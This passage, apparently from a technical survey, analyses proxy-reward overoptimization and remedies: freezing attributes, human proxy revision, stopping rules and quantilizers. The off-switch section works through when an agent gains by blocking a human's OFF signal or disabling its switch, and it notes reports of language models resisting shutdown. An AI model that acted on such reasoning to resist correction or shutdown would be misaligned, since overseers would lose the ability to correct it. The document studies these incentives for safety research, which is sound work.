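Proposition 2 requires the designer to know how true utility varies with the proxy attributes when the omitted attributes are at baseline. Freezing the omitted attributes does not correct a wrong proxy. For example, a recommender might start at (3.7, 3.7, 6, 6), where true utility is 19.4, with designers who overvalue engagement quality and use the proxy A + 3B. With C and D frozen, the agent moves to about (1.67, 5.02, 6, 6), and true utility falls to about 18.7. The designers can avoid this if they know true utility up to an added constant, or if they know only how it ranks the states in which the omitted attributes are at baseline. A proxy based only on that ranking still never rises while true utility falls, but the two may rise by different amounts.

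The other requirement is a way to detect change in attributes that nobody listed. The drift bound's guarantee would also hold for a substitute penalty that, at the chosen weight, was always at least λ × drift. Neither relative reachability nor attainable utility comes with a proof of that inequality, and the reversible change in the recommender's ranking shows that relative reachability without discounting can violate it. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, concludes that even defining low impact remains difficult. It advises researchers to say openly which part of the problem a solution depends on, instead of assuming it away.

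In the recommendation example, missing a single attribute can undo the guarantee. Suppose the designers monitor diversity and hold it at 6 but have never thought of community well-being, which can fall to −10 and frees budget as it falls below zero, as in the altered version of the example. The agent then has 74 units to spend on A and B and raises each to about 6.08. The measured drift is zero and the proxy has gained about 8.2, so the designers would conclude that true utility had risen from 16 to about 24.2. It has actually fallen to about 8.2.

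## Letting a human revise the proxy as the world changes

Freezing the omitted attributes requires detecting changes in them. A second remedy lets these attributes change but gives a human regular chances to replace the proxy. In the recommendation example, the proxy A + B (revenue plus engagement quality) is a good objective until all four attributes equal 5, and the human must replace it by then.

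### The protocol and its worst case

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell divide time into intervals of a fixed length δ. Each interval goes as follows:

1. The human sees the path that the world has taken so far and sends the agent either a proxy or the signal OFF.
2. If the signal is OFF, the agent stops. Otherwise it picks a path along which the proxy rises (if that is possible) and which would approach the proxy's highest feasible value if the agent followed it forever. If the proxy is the same as last time, the agent stays on its current path.
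3. The agent follows the path for a time δ, and the human chooses again.

If the human sends the same proxy every time, the setup is the same as the original model with a fixed proxy. The question is how much the human is guaranteed to gain by revising the proxy well.

Without further assumptions, the human's best guarantee is a gain of zero, which they get by sending OFF at once (Proposition 3). If the human sends any proxy instead, the agent can raise one proxy attribute at a small rate ε while lowering an omitted attribute at the large rate 1/ε. The proxy rises, so the agent is obeying the protocol, but true utility falls if ε is small enough. In the recommendation example with ε = 0.1, after a tenth of a unit of time A has gained 0.01 and C has lost 1, so true utility has dropped from 16 to 15.01. Shorter intervals do not help, because the agent can always choose a smaller ε. One NeurIPS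 referee for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell summarized the result by saying that an agent that can move arbitrarily far in one step is basically the same as one that nobody interacts with.

### Agents that waste nothing

The agent in that proof didn't need to destroy diversity to gain the extra 0.01 of revenue, since the baseline has 20 units of unused budget. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule out this behaviour by assuming an efficient robot, an agent that lowers omitted attributes only when doing so raises the proxy.

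A feasible state s is efficiently reachable from the starting state s⁰ if no other feasible state does at least as well on the proxy while being at least as close to s⁰ in every attribute and strictly closer in at least one. Each time the efficient robot receives a new proxy, it may visit only states that are efficiently reachable from the state it is in at that time. In the recommendation example, the robot has to use up the spare budget before it takes anything from C or D.

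Efficiency alone does not prevent overoptimization. An efficient robot that maximizes A + B without interruption still ends at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), because every unit it takes from diversity and well-being raises the proxy. The efficiency assumption sets a lower limit on what the human gets in return for each loss. If the human chooses the proxy attributes well, the exchange is favourable, at least at first.

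In Theorem 3, the human builds the proxy from the J attributes with the highest sensitivities at s⁰, each of which must be strictly more sensitive than every omitted attribute. As in Proposition 2, the proxy is true utility with the omitted attributes set to their current values. Then, in some neighbourhood of s⁰, every efficiently reachable state with a higher proxy value also has higher true utility. The theorem assumes that U and c are smooth, that U is concave (each extra unit of an attribute adds no more utility than the last) and that c is convex (each extra unit uses at least as many resources as the last).

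Let s be an efficiently reachable state near s⁰ with a higher proxy value. Multiplying the change in each attribute by the cost slope at s converts that change into units of budget.

1. Since the ranking is strict and the slopes are continuous, there are a number α and a margin g > 0 such that, near s⁰, every proxy attribute has a sensitivity of at least α + g and every omitted attribute has one of at most α − g.
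2. No omitted attribute has risen. If one had, the agent could put it back without lowering the proxy, so s would not be efficient. Let Y be the budget that the agent has released by lowering omitted attributes.
3. The total cost has not fallen. If it had, some attribute would be below its starting value, and the agent could raise it a little towards that value within the budget and without lowering the proxy. The proxy attributes have therefore absorbed at least Y.
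4. Each unit of budget adds at least α + g to true utility where it arrives and removes at most α − g where it came from. True utility has risen by at least 2gY. If Y is zero, the omitted attributes have not moved, and the whole proxy gain is a gain in true utility.

### When a proxy attribute falls

Step 4 is simple only if every proxy attribute has risen, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's published proof treats them all as rising. The proof replaces each proxy attribute's sensitivity with the lower limit α + g. For an attribute that has fallen, this understates the loss, so the inequality is reversed.

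The printed bound can fail to show that a real improvement is one. Suppose the recommender starts at (3, 5, 5.74, 5.74), which uses the whole budget, with the proxy A + B. The agent can raise the proxy by moving resources from engagement quality (B) to revenue (A) until both are about 4.12. True utility rises from about 19.49 to 19.74, even though B falls. But the bound, which uses the slopes at the starting state, is negative because it counts A's gain as 6.7 units of budget and B's loss as 8.8.

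The theorem is still true, and the efficiency assumption fills the gap in the proof. Suppose that A has risen, B has fallen, and B is now the more sensitive of the two. Moving a little budget back from A to B would bring both attributes closer to their starting values and raise the proxy, so the state was not efficient. Therefore, in an efficiently reachable state, every proxy attribute that has risen is at least as sensitive as every proxy attribute that has fallen. Let β be the lowest sensitivity among those that have risen, which is at least α + g. The proxy gained at least β per unit of budget added to the risen attributes and lost at most β per unit taken from the fallen ones. It therefore gained at least β per net unit of budget added to the proxy attributes, and step 4 follows as before.

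### How often the human must step in

Theorem 3 covers only a neighbourhood of the current state, so the human has to send a new proxy before the agent leaves that neighbourhood. If the agent's speed never exceeds v and the time between messages is δ, it can travel at most vδ between two messages. By Proposition 4, if a ball of radius vδ around the current state lies inside the neighbourhood, true utility is higher at the next message than at this one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this as requiring that the agent not change the world too quickly relative to the time people take to react.

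At the baseline (2, 2, 6, 6), the guarantee for the proxy A + B holds while A and B are both below C and D. The nearest state that breaks this condition is 4/√2 ≈ 2.83 units away. An agent that can move one unit a day therefore needs a new message at least every 2.8 days, and one that can move ten units a day needs one about every 7 hours.

The safe distance shrinks as the agent makes progress. If the agent takes equally from C and D and moves up to one unit between messages, the guarantee lasts until about (4.24, 4.24, 5.66, 5.66), where true utility is 19.8. If it moves up to a tenth of a unit between messages, the guarantee lasts until true utility is about 19.998. By revising often enough, the human can bring true utility as close to 20 as they like, but gaining the last few hundredths takes far more attention than gaining the first three units.

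Suppose the human revises the proxy so rarely that the agent optimizes each version almost completely. The first proxy, A + B, takes the world to (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0). The human sees that diversity and well-being are now the most sensitive attributes and sends C + D, which takes the world to (0, 0, 7.07, 7.07). The next proxy takes it back. True utility reaches 20 during each transition but has fallen back to 14.1 by the time the human looks. This cycle is an extreme example of how the frequency of revision matters even when the agent's changes are reversible, a point the *Alignment Newsletter* found interesting.

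Even with very short intervals, the process can stall before it reaches the optimum. The guarantee no longer applies when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, which with two proxy attributes means a tie among the top three. Neither C nor D is in the proxy at first, so an efficient robot starting from the baseline may take everything it needs from C and leave D at 6. It then reaches about (4.62, 4.62, 4.62, 6), where true utility is 19.86. The human would like it to take from D next. But whichever two of the tied attributes the human puts in the proxy, the robot may take from the third, and that exchange slightly lowers true utility.

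### Exchanging two attributes at a time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell overcome this by combining revision with freezing. In each message, the human includes only the most sensitive and the least sensitive attribute in the proxy, and the agent must keep all the others at their current values. They claim in Proposition 5 that this process converges to the best feasible state.

The following table applies the method to the recommendation example. The agent optimizes each pair fully before the human chooses the next, and ties are broken arbitrarily.

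| Round | Pair in the proxy | State (A, B, C, D) | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | (2, 2, 6, 6) | 16 |
| 1 | A and C | (5.48, 2, 5.48, 6) | 18.95 |
| 2 | B and D | (5.48, 4.47, 5.48, 4.47) | 19.90 |
| 3 | A and B | (5, 5, 5.48, 4.47) | 19.95 |
| 4 | C and D | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

In the first round, B and D use 40 units of budget, which leaves 60 for A and C. The agent splits these equally and sets both attributes to √30. The later rounds work the same way.

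The proof uses neither the efficient robot nor the speed limit, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present this method as needing the assumptions of both earlier ones. Because everything outside the pair is frozen, the agent cannot waste any attribute the proxy omits, and every proxy gain is an equal gain in true utility. The human can therefore let each exchange run as long as they like.

The proof of Proposition 5 has two parts. First, true utility never falls and cannot exceed its maximum, so it converges. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue that in the limiting state s\*, the whole budget must be in use and all sensitivities must be equal, since otherwise another exchange would raise true utility further. Second, such a state is optimal. Let α be the common sensitivity, so that each utility slope at s\* is α times the corresponding cost slope, and let s′ be any other feasible state. Since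 c is convex and c(s\*) = 0,

0 ≥ c(s′) − c(s\*) ≥ Σ (s′ᵢ − sᵢ\*) ∂c/∂sᵢ.

Since U is concave,

U(s′) − U(s\*) ≤ Σ (s′ᵢ − sᵢ\*) ∂U/∂sᵢ = α Σ (s′ᵢ − sᵢ\*) ∂c/∂sᵢ ≤ 0.

All slopes are evaluated at s\*. The conference version of the proof mistakenly swaps the slopes of U and c, with ∂U/∂sᵢ in the first line and ∂c/∂sᵢ in the middle of the second. The earlier supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch*, has them right.

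The first part has a more serious gap, because nothing in the protocol stops the agent's progress in each round from shrinking towards zero. Suppose the agent raises A from 2 to 2.1 in the first round. B is now the most sensitive attribute, so the human puts B in the next proxy, and the agent raises it to 2.15. It then raises A to 2.175, B to 2.1875, and so on, always staying below 2.2. The proxy rises in every round, and each path would reach the best state for its pair if the agent followed it forever. But the human changes the proxy each round, so the agent never has to get past the slow start of any path. True utility approaches 16.4 instead of 20.

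This cannot happen if we also assume that, in every round, the agent achieves at least a fixed share, say 1%, of the gain available from the current pair. If the sensitivities stayed unequal in the limit, the available gain would not shrink to zero, so the agent would add at least some fixed amount to true utility infinitely many times. That is impossible when true utility has a maximum. An agent that fully optimizes each pair, as in the table, meets the fixed-share assumption.

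The proof also does not account for the lower bounds. If the least sensitive attribute is already at its minimum, the agent cannot reduce it further, and the process can get stuck even though other exchanges would still help. The human should instead choose the least sensitive attribute among those that can still fall.

### The objection that a proxy is no longer needed

To rank sensitivities, the human must know how much true utility and cost change with each attribute in the current state. One NeurIPS referee for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell thought this requirement unreasonable, and also remarked that a designer with the true utility function would not need a proxy. Objectives are hard to specify in large part because people do not know which attributes their utility is most sensitive to. The cost function also seems hard to learn in a complex environment.

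Neth makes a similar objection to the pairwise method. Any attribute may become the most or least sensitive at some point, so the human must in principle be able to measure all of them. If the human can do that, it is unclear why they need a proxy.

The best reply is that a local ranking contains much less information than the whole of U. Another referee observed that Theorem 3 and Proposition 4 roughly describe gradient descent, the standard method of improving a function by many small steps, each based only on the slopes at the current point. The human likewise needs to know only what matters most now, not how good every possible world would be. If each of the four attributes had ten levels, a full table of true utility would have 10,000 entries. One round of the pairwise method needs only the 100 entries in which the two frozen attributes have their current values, so the four rounds above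 need at most 400, plus the rankings.

The ranking also doesn't need to be very precise when it matters most. At the baseline, A and B are three times as sensitive as C and D, so the human could misjudge the ratio by a factor of almost three and still choose the right attributes. Near the optimum, the ratio is close to 1, so mistakes are likely, but little is left to gain.

Theorem 3 relies on the ranking to prevent a loss. If the human puts C and D in the proxy at (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6), an efficient robot takes resources from the attributes that need them most. In the pairwise method, the freeze and the correct proxy for the pair prevent a loss. The ranking only determines which exchange comes next, so a human who sometimes picks the wrong pair wastes a round but loses nothing.

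The pairwise method also needs only the order in which true utility ranks states, not its scale. Passing U through a smooth, increasing function such as the sigmoid leaves that ranking unchanged and multiplies every sensitivity at a given state by the same positive number. The agent therefore prefers the same state in each pair, and the process ends at the same state. Neth objects that the convergence result relies on compactness, which fails in the sigmoid example. But a maximum exists without that compactness condition, because a convex cost function and a lower bound on every attribute make the set of feasible states itself compact.

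These replies do not help with an attribute that nobody has thought of. Suppose the designers rank revenue, engagement quality and diversity correctly in every round but have never considered community well-being. Using the method of Theorem 3 with an efficient robot, they would see the sum of these three attributes rise from 10 to about 17.3, with all three equal at the end. Judging by their measurements, they would appear to have found the optimum. By then the robot could have reduced well-being to 0, leaving true utility at about 17.3 as well, down from a peak of almost 20.

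Ensuring that the agent is efficient raises the same difficulty. An agent that is indifferent to diversity has no reason to preserve it when reducing it would leave the proxy unchanged. To build an agent that changes less when its options score equally on the proxy, the designer needs a way to detect changes in the omitted attributes, as with the impact penalties.

Revision is therefore most useful when an attribute can be measured but is too expensive to measure often. A company might survey its users' well-being a few times a year, which is too seldom to train a recommender on directly but often enough to choose the next proxy. Neth accepts that changing the proxy can sometimes avoid the harm, and mentions a related machine learning technique that uses several proxies at once and requires the system to do well on all of them. This technique can also miss attributes that none of the proxies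 measure.

### Whether the agent will accept a revision

Under the protocol, the agent obeys every message. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the "preservation of interactivity" key to their solution, because the agent must not hinder the human's ability to change the proxy. An agent that cares only about its current proxy has a reason to hinder it. At (5, 5, 5, 5), for example, the proxy A + B equals 10. It stays at 10 if the human switches the agent off there, but it can reach 14.1 if the agent blocks the signal.

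*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent would let a human stop it. A robot can take an action a immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth Uₐ to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot wants to maximize the human's utility but is uncertain about Uₐ.

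Suppose first that the human is rational and allows the action exactly when Uₐ is at least 0. Waiting is then worth the expected value of max(Uₐ, 0), because the human replaces every bad outcome with 0. Without the human, the robot can expect at most the larger of E[Uₐ] and 0. By Theorem 1 of the paper, waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks Uₐ could be either positive or negative.

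Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell. An assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If Rob is more confident that Alice will approve and puts the value between −10 and 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob only slightly prefers to ask.

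This result depends on the robot's uncertainty about what the human wants. If the robot is certain of Uₐ, waiting is optimal only if the human is sure to make the choice the robot already considers best. An agent that takes A + B to be the human's true utility has this certainty, so it can only regard an OFF command at (5, 5, 5, 5) as a mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a human who makes mistakes. Let the robot's belief about Uₐ be a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and let π be the probability that the human allows the action, given its value. Theorem 2 gives the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative:

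Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(correction).

π′ is the rate at which the human's probability of approval rises with the value of the action, and a correction is a case in which the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit the robot expects because corrections carry information about what the human wants, and the second is the cost it would expect if corrections came at random. The benefit is small if the robot is nearly certain or if the human's approval hardly depends on the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch.

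The formula suggests a problem with a long series of revisions. An agent that learns about true utility from each new proxy becomes more certain, which weakens its incentive to accept the next one. Designers could make the agent less certain than the evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, however, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and adding uncertainty lost more value when the robot had more actions to choose from. They also note that their game is played only once and that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

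Neth shows that even a little human error can remove the incentive to ask. Suppose that Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, because Rob mishears her or she is deceiving Rob or herself. In the confident case, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε and booking at once is worth 40, so Rob should stop asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. In the less confident case, the same calculation gives 18 − 26ε against 10, so asking remains better until ε reaches about 31%. An agent's tolerance for human error therefore depends heavily on how unsure it is. Neth argues that an agent designed to ignore the possibility of misleading answers would have a poor model of people and would do badly at many real tasks.

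In these cases Rob still values information. He would be glad to hear Alice's answer if he could then make up his own mind, but deferring means doing what she says. Neth adds that some agents may not value information. Good's 1967 theorem shows that free information never lowers expected utility, but it assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can rationally avoid evidence that might mislead it. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, and an agent that knows it may update wrongly can have reason to refuse free information.

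Recent work has relaxed other assumptions of the game, mostly with discouraging results for deference. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes a version in which deferring has a cost. If the robot is certain and the human is rational, waiting is then strictly worse than taking the better option. In the confident hotel case, any cost above 0.5 would have the same effect. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2025) lets the human and the AI each see different things. Giving them more information or communication never lowers their expected payoff from playing optimally together, but it can make the AI defer less often. In the paper's proof, the AI sees the type of code it would run, and the human knows something about their operating system's version. When the human's information improves, the AI waits for approval strictly less often in optimal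 play. A human who measures more attributes may therefore choose better proxies without making the agent any more likely to accept them.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist being shut down, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. Neth still considers keeping an agent switchable arguably more tractable than constructing the optimal proxy for every state.

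## Stopping before the proxy and true utility part

To revise the proxy well, the human has to rank the attributes by sensitivity repeatedly. A less demanding remedy is to keep one proxy and limit how far the agent pursues it. In the recommendation example, pursuing the proxy A + B (revenue plus engagement quality) raises true utility from 16 to 20 before doing any harm. The designers need to know when to stop the agent, either by watching true utility while it runs or by working out a limit beforehand.

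Neth calls the first approach "chill optimization". The designers build the best proxy they can and let the agent optimize it. When true utility starts to fall, they stop the agent, try to build a better proxy, and repeat. They need only an overall sense of whether things are getting better or worse, not by how much.

In the model, only the agent changes the world, so stopping it prevents any further loss. However, stopping guarantees neither an overall gain nor the optimum. If the recommender starts at (5, 5, 5, 5), optimizing the proxy A + B lowers true utility from the first step, so the designers can only stop at slightly less than the 20 they began with. If the agent takes only from diversity, true utility peaks at 19.86, as before, and improving on that requires a better proxy, which the designers may not find.

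Neth thinks the strategy is plausible for public policy, although a programme can continue for legal or institutional reasons after its proxy has failed. With AI, the strategy also depends on the agent letting itself be switched off.

### What a late stop costs

Suppose the agent raises the proxy by one unit a day, first using the spare budget and then taking equally from diversity (C) and well-being (D). It reaches (5, 5, 5, 5) on day 6. The following outcomes depend on how many days later the designers stop it:

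| Delay in days | State (A, B, C, D) | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |
| 1 | (5.5, 5.5, 4.44, 4.44) | 19.9 |
| 2 | (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 19.5 |
| 3 | (6.5, 6.5, 2.78, 2.78) | 18.6 |
| 4 | (7, 7, 1, 1) | 16 |

The first day of delay lowers true utility by about 0.1 and the fourth lowers it by about 2.6, by which time the whole gain is gone. Because the early losses are small and hard to see, designers who notice only a fall of half a unit or more will stop about two days late even if they monitor constantly.

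Neth points out that the effects on true utility may be delayed. Suppose that gains in revenue and engagement arrive at once, but each cut in diversity or well-being takes four days to affect anyone. True utility then climbs to 24 on day 10, more than the budget can sustain. The designers stop the agent as soon as utility begins to fall, but the last four days of cuts have yet to take effect, and utility sinks to 16. To end at 20, they would have had to stop the agent on day 6, while utility was still rising.

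It can also be hard to tell whether the agent caused a change in true utility. Neth notes that hostile actors or natural disasters may lower true utility while the agent is helping, so stopping it would lose a benefit. Outside events can also hide harm. If unrelated events improve the world by 0.6 units a day, total utility keeps rising until day 8, although the agent has been doing harm since day 6. Outside events might also keep the omitted attributes from reaching their minimum, but Neth thinks it unwise to rely on this, since such events could just as easily push the world out of the region where the proxy works.

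A company could address part of this problem by keeping a random group of users on the old ranking and comparing them with the other users. That comparison would miss any harm to the community that both groups share.

### A limit based on angles

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule that does not require observing true utility during optimization. The rule applies to Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions.

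If we treat the numbers in a policy's occupancy measure as coordinates, each policy is a point, and these points fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. A reward function is a vector with one number for each state-action pair, and a policy's value is the dot product of this vector and the policy's occupancy measure. Value therefore increases fastest in the direction of the reward vector.

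The polytope usually has fewer dimensions than the space around it, so only the part of a reward vector that lies along the polytope affects how policies rank. The angle between two reward functions is the angle between their parts along the polytope. It is zero exactly when both functions rank all policies in the same order.

If an agent starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, it first moves straight along the proxy vector. True utility rises too if its vector is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's. Eventually the path hits a face and continues along it, which turns the path away from the proxy's direction. The next face turns it further. The proxy keeps rising, but after one of these turns true utility may start to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains overoptimization this way, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward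 optimization* (2026) cites the same explanation.

The path can never turn back towards the proxy's direction (Proposition 3). If a leg gained more proxy value per unit of distance than the one before it, a straight line from the start of the earlier leg to the end of the later one would also gain more per unit of distance than the earlier leg. The polytope is convex, so that line was available, and the agent would have taken it.

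Let ψ be the angle between a step and the proxy, and let θ be an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and true utility. By Theorem 1, some true utility within the limit falls on this step exactly when

proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy vector.

The left side equals cos ψ times the length of the proxy vector, so the condition is the same as cos ψ < sin θ, or θ + ψ > 90 degrees. The proof has two directions:

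1. If true utility falls, its vector is more than 90 degrees from the step. That angle cannot exceed the angle from the step to the proxy plus the angle from the proxy to true utility, so θ + ψ must be more than 90 degrees.
2. If θ + ψ is more than 90 degrees, tilt the proxy vector directly away from the step until it is more than 90 degrees from the step. This takes a tilt of no more than θ, so the result is a possible true utility, and it falls.

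The agent should therefore stop before the first step that meets the condition. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round, and would continue only while continuing was unsafe.)

### Working the rule at 30 degrees

Suppose a recommender has one state and shows three types of item. The proxy scores clickbait 3, news 2 and spam 0. True utility scores them 2.5, 3 and 0. A policy is then the share of each type shown, and the polytope is a triangle whose corners are all clickbait, all news and all spam. The angle between the proxy and true utility is about 28 degrees. The designers do not know the angle, but they are confident it is at most 30 degrees.

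The agent starts with equal shares, where the proxy is 1.67 and true utility is 1.83. Moving straight along the proxy vector, it reaches the edge of the triangle at 60% clickbait, 40% news and no spam, where the proxy is 2.6 and true utility is 2.7. From here the agent can raise the proxy only by replacing news with clickbait. That direction is about 71 degrees from the proxy, and 71 + 30 is more than 90, so the rule stops the agent. If it had continued to 100% clickbait, the proxy would have reached 3 and true utility would have fallen to 2.5.

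The result depends on θ. If θ is 15 degrees, the rule allows the last leg because 71 + 15 is less than 90, and true utility falls just as it would without the rule. Setting θ higher than necessary is safe but wasteful, since the 30-degree limit would have stopped the agent at 2.6 instead of 3 even if the proxy had been exactly right.

Karwowski and colleagues also claim, in Corollary 1, that the stopping point has the best worst-case true utility on the path if the proxy gain per unit of distance keeps falling along it. This fails on some such paths. Let θ be 30 degrees and all vectors have length 1, and suppose the path takes one unit step 50 degrees to the left of the proxy and a second 65 degrees to the right. The rule stops the agent after the first step, with a worst-case gain of 0.17. The worst-case gain after both steps would have been 0.85, because the second step cancels most of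 the sideways movement of the first. The safety guarantee still holds, since no possible true utility falls before the stop.

Their Proposition 4 maximizes the worst case over all policies, not just those on one path. The objective is the occupancy measure's component along the proxy minus tan θ times the magnitude of its component perpendicular to the proxy. In the three-item example, this gives the same 60–40 mixture. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops the related idea of training a policy against the worst true reward that has an assumed correlation with the proxy.

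### The rule in the recommendation example

The same test works for the four-attribute example, even though the example is not a Markov decision process and its feasible states have a curved boundary instead of flat faces. The proof of Theorem 1 requires only that the proxy and the true utility both be weighted sums of the coordinates. The true utility vector is (1, 1, 1, 1), the proxy vector is (1, 1, 0, 0), and the angle between them is 45 degrees.

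From (2, 2, 6, 6), the agent moves straight along the proxy until it has used the spare budget, then curves along the boundary. At (5, 5, 5, 5), its direction is 45 degrees from the proxy, so a limit of 45 degrees stops it at that point, which is the optimum. With a limit of 60 degrees, it stops at (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6), where true utility is 19.5. If the designers wrongly choose 30 degrees, it continues to about (6.12, 6.12, 3.54, 3.54), where true utility has fallen to 19.3.

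In this example, θ measures how much the omitted attributes matter. When the proxy gives the measured attributes their correct weights, tan θ is the length of the vector of omitted weights divided by the length of the vector of measured weights. A 45-degree limit on θ therefore means that the omitted attributes together matter no more than the measured ones. Designers might believe this even if they can't score any of the omitted attributes.

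The rule also avoids the problems of chill optimization. Designers who use it do not monitor true utility, so slow surveys and unrelated events cannot mislead them. An occupancy measure covers the policy's whole future, so it includes delayed effects as long as the model of the environment includes them.

However, the designers have to measure the whole distance the agent moves, including movement in attributes the proxy omits. If they leave well-being out of this measurement, the 45-degree rule stops the agent late, at about (5.77, 5.77, 4.08, 4.08). True utility is still 19.7 there, but the guarantee no longer applies.

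### What the experiments found

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments: square grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, grids with a cliff the agent can slip off, trees of choices, and environments with random transitions between up to 512 states. For each case they drew two random reward functions, used one as true utility, and mixed the two in different proportions to make proxies at different distances from it. They varied how hard the agent optimized, from near-random behaviour to almost full optimization of the proxy.

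True utility rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This figure depends on how the researchers chose their environments and rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often a real proxy would fail. Proxies at a greater angle from true utility tended to produce larger and earlier falls, which fits the geometry. The number of states made no significant difference.

The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case. Exact steepest ascent was too expensive to compute, so the researchers used two standard training methods that approximate it, with similar results. An earlier version of the paper, by Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), gives the share of true reward lost by stopping. These are the figures for one of the two methods, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices random:

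| Environment | Mean loss | Median loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |
| Grid with a safe path | 41% | 36% |
| Plain grid | 29% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

Results varied widely around these averages. In some cases stopping lost all the true reward, and in one it gained 62%. Among the cases with overoptimization, stopping lost about 39% on average when the fall it prevented was close to zero. On the fitted trend, stopping broke even only when full optimization would have lost about a fifth of the range between the worst and best policies. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that the rule is most useful when avoiding overoptimization is essential. They also propose a bound on how far the stopped policy can fall short of the optimum, but it is loose. In the three-item example, it allows a shortfall of about 2.3, while the actual shortfall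 is 0.3.

### Whether designers could know the angle

In a comment on the researchers' blog post, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, one reader objects that the rule assumes away the real problem. If a proxy is close to true utility everywhere, optimizing it gives a nearly optimal result. The reader calls the standard examples failures of generalization rather than approximation, because the proxy fails completely once behaviour changes. For instance, when British officials offered a reward for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes.

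The objection is right about what designers rarely know, but a small angle does not require the proxy to be accurate everywhere. Suppose a recommender can show 100 items, 50 with a true utility of 1 and 50 with a true utility of −1. The proxy matches these values except that it gives one of the bad items a 2. The angle between the proxy and true utility is only 17 degrees, yet an agent that fully optimizes the proxy shows only that item, which gives the lowest possible true utility. With θ set to 17 degrees, the rule stops the agent after it has removed the other 49 bad items, because the next leg of its path would be about 84 degrees from the proxy. True utility at that point is 0.94 out of a possible 1.

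The rule can therefore handle a proxy that fails badly in a small part of the space of behaviour, but the designers have to know how small that part is. Another reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that realistic data come from only a few states and actions, whereas a comparison that weights all of them equally already contains information about generalization. A thousand observations of ordinary behaviour might show a perfect match but include no snake farming.

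Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the method and amount of data used to learn the proxy, or from an expensive but accurate evaluation of true utility, such as expert judgement. They also describe a procedure similar to Neth's cycle. When the rule stops the agent, the designers obtain a better proxy with a smaller limit on its error, and the agent continues. They prove that this procedure reaches the optimum if the error limit shrinks to zero. In the three-item example, if the designers replace the proxy with the correct scores, moving towards all news is about 81 degrees from the new proxy. The rule then lets the agent continue only once the designers can show that the remaining error is below 9 degrees.

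An angle may also overstate the danger, because it counts every error in the proxy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy in small steps towards higher expected reward. If the proxy scores an output wrongly but still below the starting policy's average, training will generally not make that output more likely, so the error is usually harmless unless the output was one of the best available. A stopping rule that ignored such errors might stop later and still protect against over-optimization, though the paper does not derive one.

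*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) replaces the angle with a limit on the proxy's error at each distance from a starting policy. If the designers know that the proxy overstates true gains by at most 0.2 per unit of distance, and the agent can move at most 3 units, the overstatement is at most 0.6. Any proxy gain above 0.6 therefore includes some true gain. The proof is a single substitution, and the paper leaves open how to establish such a limit for a real evaluator.

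Designers can also limit the agent's capabilities instead of stopping it partway. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximizing its proxy unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But the paper also proves that, for any smaller amount of information, some proxy does better than the present state of affairs if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. This result, called "Goldilocks' Law", establishes that a suitable proxy and limit exist, but designers would still have to find them.

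## Sampling from the better actions instead of taking the best: quantilizers

A stopping rule limits how far an agent moves along a path, so it doesn't apply to an agent that picks a single action from a list. Designers can still limit how selective that agent is. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that samples at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution over actions, ranked by the proxy.

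*New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes a quantilizer based on human behaviour as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The proxy directs the agent towards useful results, and the base distribution keeps it away from strategies that people would hardly ever use.

The agent chooses an action in three steps:

1. It ranks all the actions by their expected proxy score.
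2. Starting from the top, it adds up their probabilities under the base distribution until the total reaches q. If the last action would take the total past q, it counts only the part that fits.
3. It samples one of these actions, giving each a chance equal to its counted probability divided by q.

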